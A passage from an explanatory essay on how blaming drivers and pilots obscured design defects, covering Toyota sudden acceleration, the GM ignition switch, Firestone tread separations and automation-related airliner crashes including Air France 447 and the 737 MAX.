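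NASA did identify two ways in which electronics might open the throttle wide without leaving an error code. The first way required two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors. In a pedal from a car whose owner had complained, the engineers found that a tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal that can grow from tin plating, had caused a short circuit of the kind needed for the first of these faults. But warranty records lacked the pattern of error codes that such faults should usually have produced. The second way was a software malfunction in the main processor that the monitoring system missed. The engineers found no path in the code that would cause it. They warned, however, that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing could show that such complex software was free of errors.

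NASA had called electronics an unlikely cause of the large throttle openings. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was much less careful, announcing that "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." IEEE Spectrum noted that he added "Period" when speaking to the *Washington Post*. According to Circuits Assembly, scientists at CALCE, an electronics research centre, objected that a tin whisker could cause a failure that nobody would later detect.

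### Bookout v. Toyota

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Camry when she found she couldn't stop. She pulled the parking brake, which left skid marks of 100 and 50 feet, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout*. The car still crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and hit an embankment. Bookout was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

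At the trial in 2013, the software expert Michael Barr testified that several faults in Toyota's code could have caused the crash. The Camry's software ran 24 tasks at once. Barr argued that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop one of them, leaving the throttle open while the rest of the engine software kept running. NASA had thought a similar software malfunction possible but couldn't find one. In the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr wrote that he and his colleagues had found the specific defects that NASA had failed to find.

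The jury blamed the electronics, awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" (Los Angeles Times, *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case*, 2013). Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could set punitive damages. It had won three earlier jury trials, but none of them had involved Barr's software argument (Los Angeles Times, *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict*, 2013).

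A civil jury decides what is more likely than not, and this one had no record of which pedals Bookout pressed, because the event data recorder in a 2005 Camry stored nothing from before a crash. The skid marks show that she was trying to stop, which is consistent with a stuck throttle but also with a driver who wrongly believed that her foot was already on the brake. The 1989 finding on the Audi accidents is of little help here, because those began when drivers shifted out of Park and hers began at road speed. The verdict is good reason to take software faults seriously as a possible cause, but it doesn't establish how many other Toyotas accelerated for that reason or prove beyond doubt that Bookout's did.

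### The criminal settlement

In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge of wire fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Toyota Motor Corporation* (2014) sets out the deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charge after three years if Toyota kept to its terms, including accepting an independent monitor. The company admitted misleading American consumers about two safety problems, each of which caused a type of unintended acceleration.

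Those problems were sticking pedals and floor mats, Attorney General Eric Holder said in remarks reported by Courthouse News. Safety Research & Strategies (2014) highlighted Toyota's admission that it had tried to limit the floor-mat recall even though the hazard affected other models. The settlement therefore doesn't support Barr's account of the software, but it shows that a maker can be right that many drivers pressed the wrong pedal while concealing defects that endangered others.

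### Preventing pedal error

NASA's engineers noted that a brake that can override the accelerator protects against mechanical, electronic and software faults. It can't help a driver who is pressing only the accelerator. For those cases, carmakers have begun fitting systems that detect a likely pedal error and limit acceleration.

The United Nations adopted a regulation on these systems in November 2024, and it came into force on 23 June 2025. It sets requirements for approving the systems, but they did not become compulsory on that date, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. The original rule covered only passenger cars with automatic transmissions, because British data linked seven out of eight pedal errors to automatics. Amendments in force since 11 January 2026 added light goods vehicles and further test scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs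 (2026).

In South Korea, an insurer's research institute counted 567 suspected pedal-error accidents, with 160 deaths, in press reports from 2021 to 2025 (안, 2026, *‘페달 오조작’ 사고 5년 새 2배 늘어…70.5% 고령자 운전*). The annual number rose from 66 to 153, though greater press interest could explain some of the increase. Drivers aged 60 or over accounted for 70.5 per cent of the accidents. In June 2026 Hyundai announced it was extending pedal-error prevention to mass-market petrol cars. 이데일리's *'급발진 논란' 이제 그만…현대차 '페달 오조작 방지' 본격 확대* (2026) reported that many suspected cases of sudden acceleration had turned out to be pedal errors, and that the technology might reduce disputes over whether the car was defective.

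In September 2026 a driver in their seventies injured four pedestrians in the city of Jeonju. *전주 골목길서 보행자 4명 쳐버린 70대 운전자...경찰서 내뱉은 한마디는* (김, 2026) described the accident as another pedal error. The device that South Korea plans to require mainly restrains cars setting off at 8 kilometres per hour or less. The insurer's researchers want systems that also work at higher speeds. These are harder to design because a driver who floors the accelerator may be overtaking on purpose.

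## How did blaming drivers protect a faulty ignition switch and failing tyres?

Most of the drivers who reported sudden acceleration had probably pressed the wrong pedal. In the 2000s, however, a faulty ignition switch caused engines to shut off on the road in several small General Motors models. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn the switch and cut the engine. The resulting crashes looked much like those caused by inattentive drivers, and General Motors did not recall the cars until nearly ten years after the first deaths.

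### How a key could disable the airbags

An ignition key turns between Off, Accessory (which powers devices such as the radio) and Run. A spring inside the switch presses a small plunger into a notch to hold the key in place. In 2001 General Motors specified that turning the key from Run to Accessory should take at least 15 newton centimetres of torque. An early version of the switch fell short in the supplier's tests. The engineer in charge told the supplier to carry on because he didn't want to slow production or compromise the switch's electrical performance, and complained that he was "tired of the switch from hell". General Motors admitted this in a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

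The company put the switch into the Saturn Ion from 2002, the Chevrolet Cobalt from 2004 and several less popular models. McSwain Engineering (2014) measured a torque of only 9.24 newton centimetres in a switch from a 2005 Cobalt. A 300-gram bunch of keys hanging 3 centimetres to one side of the key's axis exerts about that much. The key's head had a slot instead of a round hole, which let the key ring slide to one end and gain leverage.

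If the key slips to Accessory while the car is moving, the engine stops and the driver loses power steering and power brakes, so steering and braking suddenly take much more effort. The module that triggers the airbags also shuts down, so the front airbags may not inflate in a crash. The switch could therefore help cause a crash and also make it deadlier.

The wreck held little evidence that the switch was at fault. The switch wasn't broken, and anyone who found the key in the Accessory position could assume that the impact or a rescuer had moved it. The Ion's crash recorder stored nothing once the car had lost power, so it couldn't show that the engine had stalled before the crash.

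### Candice Anderson

In November 2004 Candice Anderson was driving her 2004 Ion in Texas when it left the road and hit a tree. Her fiancé, Gene Mikale Erickson, died. Anderson went through the windscreen and barely survived. Neither was wearing a seat belt, according to Hilliard Law, her lawyer's firm.

The lack of skid marks led to the criminal case against her, according to the ABA Journal's *Ex-prosecutor seeks pardon for woman convicted after crash*. She also had a trace of the anti-anxiety drug Xanax in her system. Prosecutors charged her with intoxicated manslaughter, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of criminally negligent homicide, Claims Journal (2014) reported. She served five years' probation, paid $2,600 in fines and did 260 hours of community service.

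Missing skid marks can suggest that a driver never tried to stop. But a driver who has just lost the power brakes might also leave none, because they can't press hard enough to lock the wheels. General Motors knew about the crash and the switch at the time, but the police and prosecutors had no reason to suspect a connection.

After the recall, the former district attorney who had helped convict Anderson asked the state to pardon her, writing that nothing she did or failed to do had caused the accident. The Daily Beast's *Woman Exonerated in Fatal GM Crash* (2014) reports that a General Motors lawyer linked her crash to the switch in a letter. A judge cleared her in November 2014, ten years after Erickson's death. Without a recording from the Ion, nobody can prove that its engine cut out. But once there was a good alternative explanation, a trace of medication and a lack of skid marks were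 weak evidence of negligence. Anderson hadn't known of that explanation either, and she told CBS News, in *Texas woman cleared of death linked to defective GM ignition switch*, that she had spent years wondering whether she was at fault.

### A matter of "customer convenience"

General Motors mostly gave drivers advice and didn't need to accuse them. In February 2005 it told dealers that customers could prevent the ignition switch problem by removing "unessential items from their key chain" (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). General Motors had hired Anton Valukas, a lawyer, to find out why the recall had taken so long.

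That June two of the company's safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily turn it off. Soon after, the company announced that in rare cases a driver could cut the engine by bumping the key. It repeated the advice about key rings and told reporters that it saw no safety concern. A writer at the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* mocked the company for claiming that an accidental engine shutdown had nothing to do with safety.

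According to the Valukas report, quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*, GM staff classed stalling as a "customer convenience" issue. The label mattered because a carmaker must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of finding it, whereas a fix for an inconvenience has to justify its cost. Committees therefore debated whether each proposed fix made "an acceptable business case", and turned down a change to the key head that would have cost less than a dollar a car. The Cobalt's vehicle performance manager objected that losing power steering and brakes was dangerous and that cost shouldn't matter, but his colleagues overruled him.

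According to *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), the engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 also didn't realise that turning the key to Accessory would disable the airbags. They had decided that stalling wasn't a safety issue, so they had less reason to find out what else stopped working when the engine did.

An investigator outside General Motors linked the switch to the airbag failure after two teenagers died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006. The investigator, named Young, found that the key was in the Accessory position and the airbags had not deployed. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) recounts that he then found the company's own bulletin about the switch and five complaints to regulators about Cobalts stalling while moving. In three of the complaints, drivers mentioned that their legs had touched the ignition or key chain.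 General Motors had a copy of Young's report in its files in 2007, but none of the engineers investigating the switches said they had seen it.

Confusion doesn't explain everything General Motors did. When the company issued a service bulletin in 2005, a senior manager left out the word "stall" to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. A dealer searching for "stall" wouldn't have found the bulletin, and only about 430 customers received the key insert it recommended. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, accused Valukas of leaving out documents showing that senior management did regard stalling as a safety defect (Center for Auto Safety, 2014). Valukas was also chairman of a law firm that served as outside counsel to General Motors (Insurance Journal, 2014). His account of a company that failed to understand its own cars is well documented, but it is kinder to General Motors than an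 account of concealment would be.

### Brooke Melton and the missing part number

In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch approved a stronger one, with a longer plunger. He kept the old part number, against the company's normal practice. Investigators later noticed that airbags were failing in earlier Cobalts but not later ones. Because the part number hadn't changed, both appeared to have the same switch, so the investigators looked for another cause.

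In 2012 a group of the company's engineers visited a scrapyard to look for electrical faults. One of them noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned, so they sent a colleague to buy fish-weighing scales to measure the force. A more careful survey that May confirmed that the key turned with less force than the 2001 specification required in most of the earlier cars. When an investigator asked the switch engineer what might explain the difference from later cars, he denied making any relevant change.

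The explanation came from a lawsuit over the death of Brooke Melton, aged 29, whose 2005 Cobalt crashed in Georgia in March 2010. The car's recorder showed that the key was in the Accessory position. Her family's lawyer argued that she had lost control because the power steering failed, and did not claim that the front airbags should have inflated. Nine days before the crash, General Motors had recalled Cobalts for an unrelated steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was by itself a safety defect.

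The family's expert took two switches apart and compared them. General Motors had failed to do this in more than seven years of investigation, as the chairman pointed out at a hearing published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). The plunger was 10.6 millimetres long in the 2005 switch and 12.2 millimetres long in the new replacement part. The longer plunger and a new spring nearly doubled the torque, to 17.57 newton centimetres.

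In April 2013 the switch engineer testified under oath, and the family's lawyer showed him X-ray photographs of the two plungers. He still denied knowing of any change. The next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference. General Motors settled with the family for $5 million that August and began the recall ten months after the engineer's testimony.

### Counting the deaths and the years

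General Motors initially linked the switch to 13 deaths. A compensation fund run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and the company paid $594 million (Insurance Journal, 2015). The fund rejected 91 per cent of the 4,343 claims it received (Fortune, 2015), but its standard of proof was fairly generous. It did no technical evaluations and ignored drivers' negligence, and 61 per cent of the successful claims may have involved another factor, such as alcohol or an unfastened seat belt (Autoblog, 2015).

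So the switch probably didn't cause all 124 deaths the fund compensated. The 15 deaths that General Motors had acknowledged by September 2015 are probably too few, because the company counted only crashes in which the switch might have kept front airbags from inflating, which leaves out deaths like Melton's. The switch also didn't cause every crash that people blamed on it. Fortune's *GM Cleared in Second Verdict Over Crash Blamed on Ignition Switch* (2016) reported one of the company's courtroom wins.

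In July 2004 a mother of three died in an Ion whose airbags failed to inflate, the earliest fatal crash in General Motors' statement of facts. The recall began in February 2014, so recognition took about nine years and seven months. The 2005 announcement about knees and key rings doesn't shorten this delay, because the company admitted that drivers could turn off the engine by accident but denied that this was dangerous. Prosecutors focused on the last 20 months, when staff knew that the switch could disable airbags but the company still hadn't told NHTSA. General Motors forfeited $900 million to defer the criminal charges.

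### Why the treads came off

A few years earlier, owners of the Ford Explorer, a popular sport utility vehicle, began reporting that the tread was peeling off their Firestone tyres. A shredded tyre is much harder to overlook than a key that has turned a few degrees, so the argument was about why the tyres had failed.

The tyres had two belts of steel cord under the tread, one on top of the other. Rubber sticks poorly to the bare steel at the cut ends of the cords, and the edge of the upper belt is the most strained part of the tyre. Small cracks start there and spread between the belts over several years. If they grow large enough, the tread and upper belt can tear off at high speed, and the driver may lose control. NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001) describes this process and cites complaints that linked such failures to 192 deaths.

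Firestone at first put much of the blame on how people used the tyres. An underinflated tyre flexes more and gets hotter, which speeds up cracking. When treads came off Explorers in the Middle East, the company concluded in 1999 that most cases resulted from "low inflation pressures, improper repairs, and long tread life". Neglect surely contributed to some failures. But Ford fitted Goodyear tyres to about half of the Explorers it built from 1995 to 1997, and those tyres failed far less often. Neglect can't explain that difference unless the drivers with Goodyear tyres were much more careful.

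Ford also recommended a significantly lower pressure for the Explorer than for its Ranger pickup, so an owner who followed the instructions had less margin for a slow leak. A Ford engineering director testified that one size of the tyre wasn't robust to variations in pressure, load and speed, according to Public Citizen's *Ford, Firestone Officials Took Narrow View When Recalling Tires*. Drivers often forget to check their tyres, and a tyre that can't tolerate that neglect has a design problem even if every one that failed was slightly underinflated.

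NHTSA found weaknesses in the design of Firestone's tires. Tire manufacturers put a strip of rubber, called the wedge, between the edges of the belts to stop cracks from forming. Firestone's wedge was generally thinner than its competitors'. The company had also thinned the rubber between the belts from 0.025 to 0.021 inches in the early 1990s, and restored the original thickness in 1999. In October 2001 the agency made an initial decision that certain Wilderness AT tires made before May 1998 were defective when fitted to sport utility vehicles.

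Firestone's argument about the vehicle was stronger. NHTSA found that losing a tread was far more likely to cause a crash on a sport utility vehicle than on a pickup, and left pickups out of its decision for that reason. The Explorer also tended to carry heavier loads than the Ranger, which put more strain on its tyres. But comparing sport utility vehicles with pickups doesn't show that the Explorer was less stable than other sport utility vehicles, and the Goodyear figures make it hard to blame the Explorer for the tread separations.

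### The Decatur plant

Part of the trouble came from Firestone's plant in Decatur, Illinois, which went through a long strike in the mid-1990s, during which the company hired replacement workers and ran 12-hour rotating shifts. To test whether the dispute had affected the tyres, Krueger and Mas (2004), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, compared failures of tyres made at Decatur before, during and after it with failures of tyres from plants that weren't on strike, controlling for the year of manufacture and the tyre's age.

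Tyres made at Firestone's Decatur plant during the labour dispute were about 15 times more likely to lead to a financial claim. Monthly data suggested that defects peaked in early 1994, when Firestone demanded wage concessions, and again in late 1995 and early 1996, when replacement workers and returning strikers worked side by side. This timing suggests that the replacements' inexperience was not the whole problem. If it had been, defects should have peaked while replacements were running the plant alone. According to the essay *Econ-Atrocity*, Krueger and Mas attributed at least 40 deaths to tyres made during the dispute.

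The comparison with other plants makes this good evidence, though it doesn't show what workers or managers did differently. Much of the problem also remains unexplained, because NHTSA found that Wilderness tyres from Firestone's plants in North Carolina and Quebec were failing in much the same pattern as the recalled tyres had at the same age. Most likely, the design left little safety margin and the dispute at Decatur used it up. Sanjay Govindjee, an outside expert hired by Firestone, also blamed a combination of design, climate and manufacturing at Decatur (Modern Tire Dealer's *Final analysis of BFS tire failures announced*).

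### When two companies blame each other

Before the recall, Ford and Firestone had largely agreed that American drivers had nothing to worry about. In 1999 they began collecting used tyres in the American Southwest. They gathered 243 but cut open only seven. Six of those had separations between the belts, including a crack 19 millimetres long. Firestone nevertheless told Ford in April 2000 that the tyres "revealed no deficiencies", and Ford was about to close its investigation when NHTSA opened its own in May.

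That August Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres. It had received its first American crash claim over a tread separation nearly seven years earlier. The companies then turned on each other. In May 2001 Ford offered to replace every remaining Wilderness AT tyre on its vehicles, while Firestone insisted they were safe. NHTSA refused to act as a "referee" between them.

The quarrel between Ford and Firestone let each company concede that people had died while denying most of its own responsibility. But it also gave Ford a reason to look for faults in the tyres and Firestone a reason to look for faults in the Explorer, and both had engineers and plenty of data. Nobody with comparable resources stood to gain from finding a fault in the General Motors switch, and Anderson pleaded guilty without knowing that the switch was faulty.

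Ford had already replaced tyres in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and South America but did not tell NHTSA until the summer of 2000. Congress responded to the scandal that year with the TREAD Act, which made manufacturers report safety campaigns abroad and regularly send the agency data on possible defects. All major tyre makers were sending this data by December 2003, and it contributed to another tyre recall in 2004, according to NHTSA.

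The act was therefore in force for almost the entire time the ignition-switch problem existed. The Center for Auto Safety argues that reports General Motors filed under the new system revealed deaths from the switch as early as 2004. NHTSA didn't make the connection, even after a report it had commissioned spelled out the possible defect. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* calls this failure "inexcusable".

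## Were pilots to blame when automated airliners crashed?

Unlike Candice Anderson's car, which kept no record of what it had done before it hit the tree, airliners carry recorders that log hundreds of measurements. Investigators therefore usually know which controls the pilots moved and when. It is harder to establish what the pilots believed the aircraft was doing, which mattered more as computers took over more of the flying. Pilots made mistakes in all the crashes described here, but in each case the design made a mistake more likely, or harder to notice or correct. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the trouble began with software that the pilots' manuals did not explain.

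### A descent of 3.3 or 3,300

*Mode confusion* occurs when someone operates a machine as if it were in one mode while it is in another. It happens easily with autopilots because they have many modes, and the same action can have a different effect in each.

On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg at night and in cloud. The captain had planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The A320 had a single knob for setting either the angle or the vertical speed, and pushing it switched between the two modes, according to *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the crash. The display would have read "-3.3" in angle mode and "-33" in vertical-speed mode, where it meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute.

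At the intended angle of 3.3 degrees, the airliner would have descended at about 800 feet a minute, according to the French investigators. It instead descended at 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain after about 45 seconds, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. At the intended rate, it would have lost only about 600 feet in that time and still been well above the summit.

The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) called it "quite probable" that the pilots had mixed up modes or set the wrong number. The investigators couldn't prove this, because nothing on board recorded what the display had shown. They thought it very improbable that the control unit had changed the pilots' setting by itself, though a faulty unit on another A320 had done so three times.

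Whatever started the descent, neither pilot noticed that it was four times as steep as it should have been. They had skipped many of the checks they were supposed to call out to each other, and both were concentrating on lining up with the runway. They were new to the aircraft, with 162 and 61 hours of experience flying it. The investigators rated Air Inter's training among the best in the world but found that it focused on emergencies and neglected ordinary use of the automatic systems. Air Inter had not fitted the aircraft with a device that warns of approaching ground, and France did not require one.

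The investigators concluded that the display suited a crew who knew what the aircraft was doing but was unlikely to alert a crew who had made a mistake. They also found that at least two crews in other countries had confused the same modes without crashing, and that neither Airbus nor the certifying authorities had heard about these incidents. One airline had banned the angle mode. French rules mixed incident reporting with disciplinary proceedings, which gave pilots a good reason not to report an error they had caught in time. Blaming operators can therefore hide a defect before anyone crashes, because it discourages the reports that would reveal it. After the accident, the display was changed so that the same vertical speed appeared as "-3300".

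### How certification relied on pilots

The Commission of Investigation objected more generally to how regulators approved autopilots. The rules allowed more frequent failures if the consequences were mild. One possible fault was the control unit passing on a different number from the one the pilot had chosen. Test pilots judged this easy to notice and correct, so above 400 feet it counted as a minor failure.

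The investigators replied that whether a crew notices a fault is a matter of probability, like the fault itself. The assumed rate for this type of fault was one in 100,000 flying hours. If one crew in a hundred missed it, and missing it was always fatal, the fault would destroy an aircraft once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. Nobody had measured how often crews would miss it, and the test pilots were a poor guide because they knew the aircraft unusually well and often knew that a failure was coming.

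### An autopilot in go-around mode

Two years later, on 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. A letter from America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) describes how the pilots and the autopilot moved two parts of the tail, the elevators and the horizontal stabiliser, in opposite directions. The stabiliser is a small wing whose angle changes slowly, and the elevators are hinged surfaces along its rear edge. Pushing the control column forward moves the elevators to lower the nose.

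The copilot was flying by hand when he accidentally triggered a lever that commands a go-around, a climb away from the runway. The captain noticed and told him to disengage go-around mode. Instead the crew switched on the autopilots with the mode still active, and the copilot pushed the column forward to get back down to the landing path. The autopilots responded by tilting the stabiliser to raise the nose, and the stabiliser reached its limit 18 seconds later. When engine power increased, the elevators could no longer hold the nose down. The nose rose to 52 degrees, the speed dropped to 78 knots and the aircraft fell.

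A push of about 33 pounds on the column would have disconnected the autopilot above 1,500 feet, but not below that height in go-around mode. The autopilot also moved the stabiliser almost silently, whereas a pilot adjusting it by hand would have heard a distinctive sound. The pilots' manual warned against overriding the autopilot, so Airbus could say the crew had gone against its instructions. But the NTSB thought the accident would probably not have happened if pushing the column had disconnected the autopilot or if something had warned the crew that the stabiliser was moving.

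Airbus had good reason to expect the problem. In February 1991 the crew of an Airbus A310 approaching Moscow had resisted the autopilot in the same way, and the aircraft pitched up violently three times before they regained control. In June 1993 Airbus offered airlines a software change that would let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by pushing on the column. Airbus did not make the change mandatory, and China Airlines had not installed it on this aircraft.

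The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) lists twelve factors behind the crash, including the crew's poor coordination and late change of control, unclear descriptions in the manual, the position of the go-around lever and the lack of a warning. The Japanese investigators wanted better training, but wrote that it had limited value for pilots who had to work out a rarely used function in an emergency. They asked for the automatic system to be reviewed with this limit in mind.

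The Nagoya crash led the FAA to set up a team to study how crews worked with automation on Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker aircraft. In its report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), the team acknowledged that highly automated airliners were generally safer than earlier ones. But it found that pilots of every aircraft type had trouble keeping track of the automation's modes and often asked, "What is it doing now?" The team relied on existing reports and interviews, so it couldn't calculate how often this happened.

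Investigators cited crew error as a major factor in two-thirds to three-quarters of accidents. The FAA team thought it "too easy" to stop at crew error, and warned that training could not be the sole and permanent remedy for a design weakness. The team had also heard many times that a feature must be safe because it hadn't yet caused an accident. That attitude was harder to change because airlines often had to pay for improvements that regulators had not made compulsory, while manufacturers often paid for the compulsory ones.

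### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The computers received conflicting speeds and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, which means its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. To recover, he needed to lower the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. All 228 people on board died, although the false speed readings lasted only about a minute.

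French investigators found that the crew had not used the procedure for unreliable airspeed and had never recognised the stall. Neither copilot had practised that procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. The cockpit displayed no clear message that the measured speeds disagreed, and guidance bars on the pilots' screens may have encouraged them to keep climbing. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it could go silent when the stall was at its worst and start again when a pilot began to correct it.

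The director of the French investigation bureau, quoted by DW, attributed the Air France crash to "a crew that had not understood the situation". This is accurate, but the explanation needs to include why they hadn't. Airbus and Air France had already begun replacing the airspeed probes because of icing, and Air France modified its first aircraft two days before the crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the Air France pilots as one of its main examples.

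French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were criminally responsible for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. In 2023 a court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter, finding that they had been careless but that there was no certain causal link between their carelessness and the deaths, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeal court convicted both and imposed the maximum fine of 225,000 euros each. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) rejected the argument that only the pilots' faults had caused the crash, and criticised Air France's training. Airbus (2026) noted that the ruling contradicted earlier decisions and announced an appeal.

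AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge as saying the lower court had overlooked "the existence of the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". That is a sound objection to treating the pilots' mistakes as the whole explanation. But the appeal court also held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible", which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that the pilots held a working aircraft in a stall until it hit the sea.

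### How MCAS worked

The A320, A300 and A330 crews had at least received manuals describing the systems that confused them. The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had a system that most of its pilots had never heard of.

The MAX was the latest version of a 1960s airliner that had already had a hidden defect in its rudder. Boeing gave it larger engines to save fuel, and mounted them further forward and higher. When the nose was very high, air flowing around the engine housings produced extra lift, which made the control column feel lighter as the pilot pulled. Certification rules require the column to get heavier, so that a pilot doesn't stall the aircraft by accident. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down.

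MCAS activated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It relied on the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The MAX had two sensors for this, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor wrongly indicated a very steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down.

An early version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees and needed two triggers, a high angle of attack and the strong forces of a tight turn. In 2016 Boeing extended it to slower flight, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, so it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the second trigger. At 0.27 degrees a second, each activation could last a little over nine seconds. Pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they let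 go. Two uncorrected activations could push the stabiliser close to its nose-down limit.

On earlier 737s, pulling the column back triggered a cutout that stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down. The NTSB had mentioned such cutouts in its letter about Nagoya, as a protection that Boeing and Douglas aircraft had and the Airbus lacked. Boeing bypassed the cutout for MCAS because the software had to work while a pilot was pulling back. A pilot who naturally pulled back when the nose dropped would therefore no longer stop the stabiliser.

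### What Boeing expected pilots to do

Boeing assumed that 737 pilots would treat a false activation like any other runaway stabiliser, a failure they already trained for. It expected them to correct it with the trim switches and, if it continued, flip two cutout switches to turn off the electric motor. Boeing allowed them about four seconds to recognise the problem and react. On this basis, it classed a false activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, two steps below "catastrophic".

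Boeing had evidence that four seconds might be too short. According to the final report of the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority, published in September 2020, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. One test can't establish how long pilots usually take, but it was a reason to run more with ordinary pilots.

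In September 2019 the NTSB also pointed out that when Boeing tested false activations in the simulator, it moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the sensor failure that would have caused the movement. In a real failure, the captain's control column would shake to warn of a stall, and other alerts would show that the speed and height readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. A pilot might therefore be working through the checklist for unreliable airspeed when MCAS first moved the stabiliser. MCAS also stopped and started, unlike a typical runaway stabiliser, and the cockpit wheels that turn with the stabiliser often move by themselves on a normal flight.

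Boeing's safety case depended on the assumption that the crew would notice and correct a fault, but neither the company nor the FAA had good evidence of how often crews would do so under realistic conditions. French investigators had criticised the same assumption after the Air Inter crash.

Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. The company wanted airlines to move their 737 pilots to the MAX after a short computer course, without expensive simulator sessions. House investigators found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's training group about how widely MCAS could operate. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

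Boeing defended leaving MCAS out of pilots' manuals by arguing that pilots needed to know how to stop a runaway stabiliser, not every possible reason for one. That would be reasonable if all runaways looked alike, but they do not. Many pilots also lacked an alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert was supposed to be standard, but because of a software mistake it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017 and decided to wait until 2020 to fix it.

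### Between the two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A replacement sensor read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times with the trim switches. He then handed control to the copilot, who used the switches more briefly, and the nose dropped further each time.

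Another Lion Air crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. They eventually flipped the cutout switches and carried on to Jakarta. Their flight shows that pilots could control the aircraft despite the fault, but this crew had a third pilot riding in the cockpit, who was free to watch while the other two flew and read checklists. The crew also failed to record in the aircraft's log that the captain's column had shaken throughout the flight or that they had used the cutout switches. Recording this might have led the airline to ground the aircraft.

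In early November the FAA ordered airlines to remind crews of the runaway-stabiliser procedure. The order didn't mention MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines a few days later. When Indonesian investigators released their preliminary report on 27 November, Boeing stressed that the earlier crew had used the cutout switches and noted that the report didn't state whether the second crew had. Boeing also assured the public that the MAX was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown. Its statement suggested that a better crew would have saved the aircraft, though it did not directly accuse the dead pilots.

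In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that, without a change to MCAS, the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, an average of one every two or three years. The analysts reportedly assumed that about one crew in a hundred would fail to respond correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the estimate became public only at a House hearing a year later.

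On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its left sensor had failed just after take-off. This crew had read about MCAS after the Lion Air crash and flipped the cutout switches. They then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser, but the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew apparently switched the electric motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

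Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA followed on 13 March. On 4 April Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, acknowledged that a false sensor reading had activated MCAS on both flights and accepted that Boeing had to remove the risk. This recognition came a little over five months after the Lion Air crash, much faster than with the ignition switch. But later that month Muilenburg still made the earlier argument, telling reporters that in some cases the pilots had not completely followed Boeing's procedures.

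### Could the pilots have saved the aircraft?

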